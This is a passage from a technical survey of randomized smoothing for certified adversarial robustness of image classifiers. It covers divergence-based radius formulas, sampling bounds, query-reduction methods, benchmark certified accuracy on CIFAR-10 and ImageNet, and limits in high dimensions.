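A computer can find that distribution by adding one coordinate's term at a time. In the earlier case of Laplace noise against ℓ∞ perturbations, a larger change to any coordinate increases H_γ for every γ, so the worst shift changes every coordinate by R. On CIFAR-10 the sum has 3,072 terms and is very nearly normal. For a 99-to-1 vote, the radius is about 0.042b, compared with 0.033b under KL. The differential method of Yang and colleagues also gives 0.042b.

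If the noise has no convenient structure, we can estimate the divergence by sampling. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* draws N samples from ρ, averages max(λ − r, 0), and allows for an error of λ√(ln(2/η)/(2N)), where η is the permitted probability of failure. With 100,000 samples, η = 0.001 and λ = 15, the error is 0.09, enough to reduce a worst-case share of 0.59 to the critical 0.5. Sampling from ν and averaging max(1 − γ/r, 0) is better. This quantity is always between 0 and 1, so the error falls to 0.006. Neither estimate needs queries to the base classifier, and we can use the same table of estimates for every input.

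Sampling does not identify the worst δ, and a reviewer of the same paper pointed out that finding it is intractable in general. The exact method of Yang and colleagues has the same limitation. Their level set method computes the probability of the region r > γ under ρ and under ν by adding up contributions from surfaces of constant noise density. It works when these surfaces are spheres or cubes and the worst direction is known. These two probabilities are enough to compute H_γ, so hockey-stick certificates are also feasible wherever the level set method applies. Without enough symmetry, the method gives only an upper bound on the radius, which is not a certificate.

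Their differential method avoids this problem by giving a lower limit on the radius, often as a formula, and the loss can be very small. For noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂√n), they found the limit slightly loose in 2 and 4 dimensions and indistinguishable from the exact radius in 32 and 1,024.

The original case for the framework was its generality. In a passage that Yang and colleagues quote, Dvijotham and colleagues describe KL and Rényi divergences as computationally attractive for many kinds of noise, and hockey-stick divergences as theoretically attractive because they are optimal for votes. This division is sensible, but hockey-stick divergences are also useful for some non-Gaussian noise. When the exact radius for votes is available, as it is for well-studied noise, there is little reason to use a KL radius. KL and Rényi divergences remain useful for complicated noise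 when we can bound them but cannot find the worst shift at every threshold. This comparison applies only to votes, since a χ² certificate based on scores can exceed the Neyman–Pearson radius, as we saw earlier.

### Certificates as hypothesis-testing curves

Cohen and colleagues dropped the name PixelDP, which refers to differential privacy, because their improved analysis did not involve privacy. But the early radii were small because the first certificates used the privacy condition, H_γ ≤ β at γ = e^a, with only one pair (a, β) at a time, not because they relied on privacy. Differential privacy researchers now also work with the privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid β for every a. The profile includes every hockey-stick divergence, so it contains everything needed for an exact certificate.

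*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) states certification in terms of the trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible false negative rate for each false positive rate. For a Gaussian shift of s standard deviations and a false positive rate of α, the curve's value is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − s). If α is the share of noisy inputs not classified as A before the perturbation, this value is the lowest share that can be classified as A after it. The paper credits Lyu and colleagues with this connection in 2024, and says that the f-divergence framework and *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* had already used the idea implicitly.

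The paper then replaces the curve with the privacy profile β(a). The prediction is stable if

max over a of e^(−a)·(pA − β(a)) + max over a of e^(−a)·(1 − pB − β(a)) > 1.

The first maximum is a lower bound on A's share after the perturbation, because the privacy condition requires pA to be at most β(a) plus e^a times the new share. The second is a lower bound on the share that does not go to the rival. If the two bounds add up to more than 1, A must have more votes than the rival. For the 99-to-1 vote and a shift of 2.326σ, both maxima are 0.5 and occur at e^a = 1/15, so the sum is exactly 1 and the test just fails. The threshold is 1/15 instead of 15 because the privacy condition compares the two distributions in the opposite order.

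This formulation gives the same Gaussian radius as before, but it also makes a large body of privacy software usable. The authors approximate each source of randomness on a grid and combine them with Google's differential privacy library. The library returns an upper bound on the combined profile, so numerical error can only shrink the certificate. It can also combine different kinds of noise for which nobody has a formula, which considerably weakens the feasibility objection. The authors use it mainly to certify against altered training data. They also test different kinds of perturbation separately and keep the worst result, instead of first merging their profiles. In the example with one uniform and one Gaussian coordinate, this would certify the prediction that merging the balls fails to certify.

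## Turning a finite number of queries into a guarantee

The radii in the last three sections assume we know pA and pB exactly. For a real network, we have only vote counts from a finite number of noisy inputs, and the certificate has to allow for an unlucky sample. The usual algorithm comes from Cohen and colleagues and takes about 100,000 queries per input.

### The algorithm

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies of x, typically 100, and query the base classifier on each. Call the most frequent class A.
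2. Draw N fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the K votes for A.
3. Calculate a lower bound on pA that is correct with probability at least 1 − η, where η is typically 0.001.
4. Take 1 minus this bound as an upper bound on pB.
5. Put both bounds into the convex check. Return A and the largest radius that passes, or abstain if none does.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the smallest value of pA that gives K or more votes with probability at least η. It equals the η-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters K and N − K + 1, or zero if K = 0. The procedure is still standard. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), for example, uses the same two samples and the same bound to protect perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints used to match copies of an image.

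If A gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the lower bound on pA is 0.9890. Using this bound instead of the observed share of 0.99 reduces the KL radius from 1.797σ to 1.770σ and the exact radius from 2.326σ to 2.290σ. If A gets 990 of 1,000 votes, the bound is 0.976, the KL radius is 1.54σ and the exact radius is 1.98σ. Step 5 needs no queries, and keeping the largest of several radii needs no correction for how many were tried, because each radius is a fixed function of the same bound.

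Step 4 reduces the certified radius only slightly when one rival gets nearly all the remaining votes, which Cohen and colleagues found to be typical. It reduces the radius more when those votes are scattered, and the algorithm abstains on the earlier split of 45%, 30% and 25%. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a separate bound for the runner-up can still certify such a prediction. With 100,000 votes and the 0.1% error divided among three bounds, one for each class, the exact formula certifies a radius of 0.19σ for this split.

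### Why the guess needs its own sample

Suppose A and B each have exactly half of the true votes, so that no certificate would be valid. If we used one sample for both steps, we would pick whichever class happened to be ahead and then bound its share using the same votes. We would issue a false certificate if either A's or B's count were too high, so the error probability would double to 0.2%. If we instead choose the class using a separate sample, only a high count for that class can produce a false certificate, and the error probability stays at 0.1%.

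The guarantee holds even if the guess is wrong. If the first sample picks a class with less than half of the true votes, the lower bound on that class's share will exceed one half with probability at most η, and otherwise the algorithm abstains. Hayes uses the same sample sizes but also sets a 0.1% error level for the guess, which the proof by Cohen and colleagues does not require.

### Abstention

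The procedure abstains unless class A gets about 50.5% of 100,000 votes or 55% of 1,000. An input close to a decision boundary may never get a certificate, however many queries we make.

The certificate covers the exact vote, but a deployed system takes a smaller sample and abstains if the top two counts are too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues made each prediction from 100 queries in 0.15 seconds and abstained on 12% of inputs. They abstained on 4% with 1,000 queries and 1% with 10,000.

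An adversary can make the deployed system abstain without violating the certificate. A perturbation just inside the certified radius may leave A with barely more than half of the votes, and the system will then usually abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying that A wins by a margin. In the divergence-ball framework, we only have to subtract the margin from φ. If we require A to keep 60% of a two-class vote, the exact radius shrinks by 0.253σ, and a system that takes 1,000 votes will abstain only about 0.1% of the time anywhere within the smaller radius.

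### What a 0.1% error probability means

For a single input, η limits the probability, over the random noise, that the algorithm returns a radius within which the prediction can change. It does not limit the share of issued certificates that are false. If we ran the algorithm on 10,000 inputs, all on a decision boundary, we might get ten certificates, all of them false.

In a test set of 10,000 images, the expected number of false certificates can be as high as ten, and the guarantee gives almost no assurance that every certificate is correct. Setting η to 0.0000001 makes all 10,000 results correct with probability at least 99.9%. The largest exact radius that 100,000 votes can certify then falls only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

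Researchers usually want the certified accuracy instead, and a few false certificates barely change it. Cohen and colleagues prove a correction for m test images. If the algorithm certifies a share Y/m of them correctly at some radius, then with probability at least 1 − q the true certified accuracy is at least

(1/(1 − η)) · (Y/m − η − √(2η(1 − η) ln(1/q)/m) − ln(1/q)/(3m)).

With η = q = 0.001, a measured 50% becomes at least 49.0% for 500 images and 49.8% for 10,000. This correction accounts only for false certificates. With 500 images, the choice of images is a larger source of uncertainty, adding a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

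### The sampling ceiling

Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about pA. If A's true share is pA, all N votes go to A with probability pA^N. Setting this equal to η gives the best lower bound N votes can provide, η^(1/N). No input can get a larger radius than this bound allows, even if the base classifier returns A everywhere.

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on pA | Largest KL radius | Largest exact radius |
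|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.18σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.90σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 2.43σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 2.86σ | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 3.24σ | 4.35σ |

The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of votes, N. At η = 0.001 the KL ceiling is approximately σ√ln(N/27.6), so doubling it from 2.86σ would take nearly five quadrillion votes. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying 4σ takes about 100,000 samples, but that figure is a rough reading of a curve, and the exact formula gives about 218,000.

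A loose divergence therefore certifies a smaller radius from the same number of queries and needs more queries to reach a given radius. The exact bound reaches 2.86σ after about 3,300 unanimous votes, while the KL bound needs 100,000. Increasing σ raises the ceiling in proportion, but the base classifier then has to classify noisier inputs. The ceiling also explains why published accuracy curves, after declining gradually as the radius grows, drop abruptly to zero. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 votes, the drop comes at a radius of 0.95.

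### Bounding an average of scores

When a certificate uses only votes, a bound on pA is enough to compute the dual. A full-information certificate instead depends on the average of (λf)*(κ − φ). A sample average can be too low by chance, which would make the certificate unsafe, so we need an upper confidence bound.

The conjugate never decreases and φ lies between −1 and 1, so every sampled value lies between (λf)*(κ − 1) and (λf)*(κ + 1). Let W be the distance between these limits. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − η, the true average exceeds the sample average by at most

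W · √(ln(1/η)/(2N)),

or 0.0059W for 100,000 samples and η = 0.001. For the coin with λ = 0.8 and κ = 0.6, W is 2.75, so the worst-case average of 0.2 would typically come out as 0.184.

W grows quickly as λ falls. The earlier χ² example with mean 0.6 and variance 0.04 needs λ = 1/30 at the edge of its certified range, which makes W about 20.8 and the margin 0.12. KL is even more sensitive because its conjugate is exponential. For χ² we can get a tighter bound by bounding the mean and the variance separately, with half the error probability for each. The variance is at most the average of (φ − a)² for any fixed a, so we can take a from the first sample. If the sample averages match the true values, the certified radius in this example falls from 1.52σ to 1.40σ with 100,000 samples, and to 0.87σ with 1,000.

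The problem of the guess returns when choosing λ and κ. Suppose every score in the sample is +1. The sample contains no low scores for an adversary to make more common, so the multipliers that look best on it give a worst-case average of nearly 1 for a ball of any size. The remedy is to choose λ and κ on one sample, then keep them fixed and evaluate the bound on a fresh one. By weak duality, poor choices can only shrink the radius. In one version of their method, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*) similarly choose a threshold with one set of noise draws and validate it with another. They note that both sets can use the same underlying inputs, because only the noise has to be fresh.

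The alternative is a bound that holds for many multipliers at once. If we fix a grid of 100 pairs (λ, κ) in advance and divide η by 100, the Hoeffding margin for each pair grows by 29%, and we can choose the best pair on the same sample. We could also bound the whole distribution of scores with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers every λ and κ but weakens the certificate for extreme predictions. With 100,000 samples, we have to allow a probability of 0.0059 that the score takes its lowest possible value, so the KL ceiling falls to 1.94σ.

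No method of this kind can remove the ceiling, because even if all 100,000 scores are +1, the true distribution might put probability 0.00007 on −1, which again gives a KL ceiling of 2.86σ. Scores help when predictions are less extreme. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* reports that using the distribution of scores gives better certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than a simpler baseline does.

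### What "black box" requires in practice

*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* presents a method that needs only black-box access to the model, not its weights, gradients or architecture. The method's other requirements are more demanding than the term "black-box" suggests.

The first is a large number of queries. On a single graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. They certified 500 ImageNet images, which takes about 15 hours at that rate. The full validation set of 50,000 images would have taken 64 days.

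The user must also control the noise, drawing it independently for each query from the stated distribution. Rounding, resizing or compression after the noise is added does not invalidate the guarantee, because we can treat it as part of the base classifier. In deployment, the adversary must not be able to predict the noise. Someone who knew the draws could look for a perturbation that changes those particular votes, even if the exact vote is stable.

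Finally, the base classifier has to tolerate the noise. The theorem holds for any classifier, but one that guesses on noisy images will get no useful radius. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on a 224-by-224 colour image has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radius is at most 1.9, so the noisy images look nothing like ordinary training data. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained with noise, and Hayes found this necessary too. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists the need for noise training as a main limitation of smoothing, because it raises the cost of training, lowers accuracy on clean images and prevents direct certification of off-the-shelf models. Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid retraining in some experiments by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the image to an existing vision transformer. The certificate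 then covers the two models together.

### Reducing the number of queries

We can avoid many of the queries when we need only a small radius. To certify a radius of 0.14 with σ = 0.5, the exact bound requires pA to be above 0.610, and 14 unanimous votes can show this at η = 0.001. We could check after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 votes and stop as soon as a check certifies the radius. The four checks must split the error probability, but this lowers the final exact ceiling only from 3.81σ to 3.77σ, and each input keeps its full guarantee.

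*RRISE* (2026) describes two existing ways to use fewer samples while keeping the sampling certificate. One draws fewer samples for easy inputs than for ambiguous ones, and the other reuses information across related classifiers. *RRISE* itself infers the radius with a surrogate estimator, so the radius is a certificate only if the surrogate's error is also bounded.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a normal approximation to predict how the radius shrinks with fewer samples, which helps in choosing a budget. The approximation can't replace the Clopper–Pearson bound because it can overstate the radius. For 990 votes out of 1,000, the exact radius formula gives 2.06σ with the approximation and 1.98σ with Clopper–Pearson. For a unanimous vote, the approximation would give an infinite radius.

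Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the number of queries much further by weakening the guarantee. Their method, ProxC, approves a prediction if the model's score on one noisy copy of the input is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they collect 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs and run the full certificate, which needs many queries, on each. Only inputs that fail this certificate can be falsely approved. They then choose the lowest threshold at which ProxC approves such inputs rarely enough.

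The false-approval rate on clean calibration inputs must be low enough to allow for the adversary. The Neyman–Pearson bound that gives the exact radius also gives this limit. Suppose we tolerate false approvals on 5% of inputs. With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of 0.14 can raise a false-approval rate of 2.7% to at most 5%, so the rate on clean calibration inputs must be no more than 2.7%. The table gives this limit for larger perturbations, along with the share of ImageNet inputs that each method approved using a ResNet-50.

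| Radius | Allowed rate on clean inputs | Full certificate | ProxC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 64.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.41% | 54.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.083% | 45.5% | none |

The last row follows from the size of the calibration set. The method adds one to the count of false approvals as a safety correction, so it needs about 1,200 calibration inputs before the rate can fall below 0.083%. A version that draws thousands of noise samples per calibration input can reach this radius. With the vision transformer and 20,000 samples per input, it approved 38.9%, compared with 59.8% for the full certificate.

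ProxC certifies with one query but needs 50 more to find the class by vote. The full certificate used 2,000 queries in these experiments, about 39 times as many, and even that was far below the usual 100,000. Another experiment used the proxy as a first filter and ran the full certificate only on inputs that the proxy rejected. At a radius of 0.14, this approved 72.4% of inputs but needed 829 queries on average, only 2.4 times fewer than the full certificate alone. A third option takes both the class and the approval from a single noisy copy of the input, but its guarantee covers only that one random prediction, not the smoothed classifier.

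The standard certificate is wrong with probability at most 0.1% for any input, even one chosen by an adversary. ProxC guarantees only that, averaged over future inputs and calibration sets, at most 5% of inputs are approved even though a perturbation has changed the prediction. Since ProxC approved 56% of inputs at the smallest radius, this tolerance would permit about 9% of its approvals to be false, although measured false approvals were only 2.3% of all inputs. The errors may also be concentrated in rare classes, and the guarantee fails if the clean inputs no longer resemble the calibration set. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend ProxC for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the more computationally intensive standard certificate.

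## Certified accuracy on image and audio benchmarks

A radius formula gives the certified radius for a given vote, but experiments are needed to find out how often a real network produces such votes. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least R. It depends on the formula, the noise and how well the base classifier performs under that noise. Many published comparisons change more than one of these at once.

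*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* tests its framework on several image tasks and one audio task, with more than one kind of perturbation. The paper reports gains over earlier methods in "computation time or certified robustness", so the framework may not have certified larger radii on every task.

### KL certificates against earlier formulas

Hayes tested KL certificates on 400 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-110 network and 400 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. Each certificate used the standard two samples of noisy copies, one of 100 and one of 100,000. Hayes trained and certified the networks with generalised Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, which is Laplace noise for ℓ1 perturbations and Gaussian noise for ℓ2. Under this definition of σ, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.177, so the ℓ2 radii are not directly comparable with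 those from papers where σ = 0.25 is the standard deviation.

For ℓ2 perturbations, the KL certificates were better than those of Lecuyer and colleagues at every radius and about as good as the Rényi certificates of Li and colleagues. The formulas predict this similarity to the Rényi certificates, since the KL radius for a 99-to-1 vote is only about 6% smaller than the Rényi radius.

For ℓ1, the KL certificates were slightly weaker than those of Lecuyer and colleagues, and both were well below the exact Laplace radius of Li and colleagues. The KL certificates came last because Hayes takes the KL divergence caused by an ℓ1 shift of size R to be R/σ, although we saw earlier that the largest possible value is R/σ + exp(−R/σ) − 1. With the looser figure, a 99-to-1 vote gives a certified radius of 1.61σ, compared with 2.30σ from the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues. The correct divergence raises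 the KL radius to 2.54σ, still well short of the exact 3.91σ, and makes it larger than the radius from their formula for every two-class vote.

Hayes also attacked the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier, using gradients averaged over 1,000 noisy copies, and found adversarial examples at 2 to 2.5 times the certified ℓ2 radius. This could mean the certificate is loose or the attack is weak, and Hayes leaves the question open. The choice of KL can explain only part of the gap, because with 100,000 votes the exact radius is never more than about a third larger than the KL radius. The rest must come from the attack or from the networks, which may be more robust than the worst classifier with the same votes.

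### Laplace noise against uniform noise

Yang and colleagues ran a larger ℓ1 comparison, with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. They trained a separate network for each type and level of noise, and certified with 100,000 samples and a 0.1% error probability. The Laplace and uniform rows below use the exact radius for each type of noise. The third row adds stability training, which penalises a network for making different predictions on a clean image and a noisy copy.

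| Certified accuracy at ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 25% |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 28% |

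For every method, these figures slightly overstate the accuracy of a single network. Yang and colleagues report the best result over all noise levels at each radius, so neighbouring columns may come from different networks. A single deployed network has to use one noise level and will do worse at some radii.

To check whether uniform noise has a better certificate, we can give both noises the same standard deviation σ in each coordinate and compare their exact ℓ1 radii for the same two-class vote.

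| pA | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.158σ | 0.346σ |
| 0.9 | 1.138σ | 1.386σ |
| 0.99 | 2.766σ | 1.697σ |

Uniform noise gives the larger radius only when pA is below about 0.94. For more confident votes, Laplace noise gives the larger radius, and its advantage keeps growing because the uniform radius can never exceed √3·σ. So if two networks were equally good at classifying noisy images, the one using uniform noise would have larger radii on uncertain images but smaller radii on easy ones.

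Yang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with simpler architectures to find out where uniform noise's advantage came from. A plain fully connected network had the same accuracy under Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise at a given σ. Uniform noise still gave it the highest certified accuracy, but by a smaller margin. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, was much more accurate under uniform noise, and the difference was greater still with the Wide ResNet. They conclude that some of the improvement comes from a larger certified radius for the same share of votes, but "much more" of it comes from how well the network trains.

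Two further experiments examined why uniform noise is easier to learn. Applying a fixed random-looking rotation to only the images reduced the advantage, while rotating only the noise eliminated it. A likely reason is that each coordinate of the rotated noise is a weighted sum of thousands of independent terms, which is close to Gaussian whatever the original noise was. The convolutional networks seem to benefit from noise that is uniform in each pixel, an effect the certificate does not predict.

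Results at the largest radii show how much noise a trained network can tolerate. To certify an ℓ1 radius of 4 with uniform noise, the noise range must extend at least 4 to either side of each pixel intensity, even though intensities only run from 0 to 1. A quarter of the ImageNet test images were still certified at this radius.

### What a fair test of the certificate holds fixed

Certificates are easy to compare fairly because each one is a formula applied to vote counts. We can draw noisy copies of the test images once from a single noise distribution, classify them with one trained network, and apply every formula to the resulting counts with the same error probability. Any difference in certified accuracy then comes from the formulas.

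With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, certifying an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 requires a lower bound on pA of at least 84.1% under the exact formula and 89.8% under KL. Using KL therefore lowers certified accuracy by the share of test images that are correctly classified and have a lower bound between these two values. If most images have lower bounds well outside this range, that share will be small and the looser KL certificate will look almost as good as the exact one. At σ = 0.25, the thresholds for the same radius are 97.7% for the exact formula and 99.5% for KL.

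The comparison by Hayes comes fairly close to this standard, since each rival method is a formula applied to the same two vote bounds. Isolating the effect of the noise is much harder. Yang and colleagues tested networks on noise they had not been trained on, and every network did best on its own training noise. Changing the noise while keeping the network fixed therefore favours the training noise. Retraining for each noise is fairer, but the result then reflects both the noise and the training.

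*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* includes a table of CIFAR-10 baselines that gives a rough idea of certified accuracy at ℓ1 radius 0.5.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training: ordinary images to images with Laplace noise | 12.8% | 60.4% |
| Certificate: Lecuyer and colleagues' to the exact Laplace radius | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| Noise: Laplace to uniform, with a network trained on each | 60.4% | 69.8% |

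Training on noisy images improves accuracy far more than anything else here. Without it, accuracy is close to the 10% a classifier would get by always guessing the same class. The better certificate adds about 5 percentage points, and changing the noise adds about 9.

Even these rows are not a perfectly controlled test. The exact Laplace radius is at least as large as the radius of Lecuyer and colleagues for every vote, so on identical counts it must certify at least as many images. Yet at radius 2.0 its certified accuracy is 16.3%, against 17.0% for theirs. The two rows must differ in something besides the formula, such as the trained network or the noise samples, so differences of about a percentage point between methods shouldn't be taken seriously.

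The clearest example of training alone improving certified accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations comes from comparing two studies that used the same certificate. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images correctly at a radius of about 0.5. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman and colleagues raised this to 56% by designing an attack on the smoothed classifier and training a ResNet-50 on the resulting adversarial examples.

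### Results from 2025 and 2026

The figures above for sampling-based methods are all older results. Many of the best recent ℓ2 results come from denoised smoothing, in which a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) cleans each noisy copy of the input before an existing classifier labels it.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports new best results for ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser estimates the noise in a single step and subtracts the estimate, which leaves the clean image plus σ times the estimation error. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the denoised versions moved steadily further from the originals as σ increased. An ordinary classifier has not been trained on images with this kind of error, so Hedayatnia and colleagues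 search for the noise that makes the denoised image most confusing to the classifier and train the classifier on the result. This loses some of the convenience of denoised smoothing, because an off-the-shelf classifier must now be retrained, which requires access to its weights. The certificate is still the Gaussian formula of Cohen and colleagues.

No single noise level σ is best at every radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), another recent improvement, therefore chooses σ separately for each input. This would break the certificate if done carelessly, because an adversary could move the input to a point where the system picks a different σ, and the perturbed distribution would no longer be a shifted copy of the original.

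Their solution is to smooth the choice of σ as well. One smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list and has its own certified radius, within which its choice cannot change. A second smoothed classifier then classifies the image using that σ. Within the first radius σ is fixed, so the usual certificate applies to the second classifier, and the final certified radius is the smaller of the two. The permitted error probability is split between the two stages.

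Sun and colleagues report relative gains in certified accuracy over earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input. They report gains of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, and of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Because the gains are relative, 15.6% would raise a certified accuracy of 50% to about 58%. The extra stage adds about 60% to the computing time for each prediction. Sun and colleagues too use the Gaussian radius of Cohen and colleagues.

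Neither of these advances needed a new divergence or used KL or Rényi balls. The 2019 formula is exact for Gaussian noise and votes, so researchers can get higher certified accuracy from the same information only by improving the votes.

The highest recent ℓ1 figures come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, which reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 86.1% at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3.0. The best sampling baseline in its table, still uniform noise with the certificate from 2020, gets 69.8% and 29.2%. The method replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation and calculates the effect of the noise on that approximation, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. But the calculation needs the network's derivatives, so the method is not black-box, and its result is a guarantee about the real network only if the approximation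 error is also bounded. These figures therefore should not be ranked alongside certificates based on sampled votes.

### Do certificates make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. One reason they give is that wrong predictions can also have certificates, as noted in the background section, so a deployed system may report a large radius for an image that an attacker has already altered. They conclude that a certificate does not show whether an input has been attacked, and that only a missing certificate is a reliable signal to act on.

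Cullen and colleagues also worry that certificates could help attackers. An attacker who sees the certified radius knows that smaller perturbations cannot change the input's class and can skip them. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This helps only against attackers who cannot query the base classifier, because anyone who can query it can calculate the radius themselves.

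Other objections concern the benchmarks and the software. A radius of 2 is hard to interpret on an unfamiliar dataset, because every image might lie within that distance of the one being certified, or none might. Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may not carry over to the data a company uses. A proof about real numbers also does not automatically cover a program that rounds them. Researchers in differential privacy have found attacks that exploit rounding, and Cullen and colleagues suggest following the example of OpenDP, an open-source privacy project that checks both its code and its proofs.

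Cullen and colleagues accept that an incomplete guarantee is better than none, but they expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other defences, so that certification becomes "security theatre". They may be right, though they support this prediction mainly by analogy with differential privacy, not with a study of people who rely on certified models.

Suppose the system receives an altered image x′ and certifies its prediction with radius R. The certificate means that the classifier gives the same class to every input within R of x′. If the attacker moved the image by no more than R, the original x is one of those inputs, so the classifier would have given it the same class. The certificate doesn't show whether an attack took place, but apart from the small sampling error, it rules out the possibility that an attack of size R or less changed the prediction. If a certified prediction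 is wrong, either the classifier would have made the same mistake on x or the perturbation was larger than R.

This is a real security property, and Cullen and colleagues accept a version of it for attackers known to stay within the certified norm and radius. The disagreement is about whether real attackers stay within those limits, and the benchmark radii are not encouraging. Changing every number in a 224-by-224 colour image by one level out of 255 would be invisible to almost anyone, yet the change has an ℓ2 size of 1.52, about three times the radius of 0.5 at which the 2019 networks certified roughly half of ImageNet. A certificate at that radius rules out many attacks that spread a smaller total change over the image or concentrate it in a few pixels, but not every change a person would fail to notice.

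## Limits in high dimension and what more information buys

Changing every colour value in a 224-by-224 image by one level is invisible and has an ℓ2 size of 1.52. At twice the resolution, the same change has an ℓ2 size of 3.04, but certified ℓ2 radii stay about the same. Yang and colleagues proved that no choice of noise or divergence can fix this while the certificate uses only vote probabilities. Avoiding this limit requires measuring something else about the classifier or restricting the attacker.

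### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers any smoothing scheme, meaning any rule that assigns a noise distribution to each input. The noise may even change shape from one input to the next. Yang and colleagues call a scheme useful if it meets two conditions, for some positive numbers R, s and a:

- Robustness: if any base classifier gives a class at least 1/2 + s of the votes at x, that class keeps at least half of them at every input within R of x.
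- Accuracy: for any two inputs at least 1 apart, there is some base classifier whose vote shares at the two inputs differ by at least a.

The accuracy condition excludes noise so wide that all inputs look the same, which would give a huge radius and a useless classifier. If we measure distances in the ℓp norm and s/a is below a certain constant, the theorem says that

R ≤ constant · (s/a)^(1/4) · min(1, n^(1/p − 1/2)),

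where n is the number of values in the input. Gaussian noise achieves this dependence on n for every p. The table shows the last factor.

| Norm | Factor | CIFAR-10, n = 3,072 | ImageNet, n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ4 | n^(−1/4) | 0.134 | 0.051 |
| ℓ∞ | n^(−1/2) | 0.018 | 0.0026 |

If intensities run from 0 to 1, one grey level is 0.0039, so the ℓ∞ factor for ImageNet is about two-thirds of a level. The theorem gives a rate without specifying the constant, but real certificates are no better. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0013, a third of a level. Any altered 8-bit picture differs from the original by at least one level in some pixel value, so this ℓ∞ certificate covers only the original picture.

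### Why the radius shrinks

When the noise has the same shape at every input, a rough version of the argument takes three steps.

1. By the accuracy condition, moving one number by 1 changes the noise distribution by at least a in total variation. Split this into tiny moves of size h. Each has the same effect, so each contributes at least ah.
2. Now move all n numbers by h, each either up or down. The effects of different numbers can partly cancel, but not for every choice of signs. For at least one choice, the total variation is about √n times the effect of a single number, or ah√n up to a constant.
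3. If this is much larger than s, some classifier can lose a lead of s. So h can be at most of order s/(a√n). The whole move has ℓp length h·n^(1/p), which gives the rate n^(1/p − 1/2).

Changing all n input coordinates by the same amount, instead of just one, makes the perturbation √n times longer under ℓ2, which cancels the attacker's gain. The length doesn't change under ℓ∞, so the gain remains.

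The full proof treats smoothing as a map that must send close inputs to close distributions and distant inputs to distant ones. The cotype-2 constant, a quantity from the geometry of normed spaces, limits how faithfully any such map can preserve distances. For ℓ∞, this constant grows like √n.

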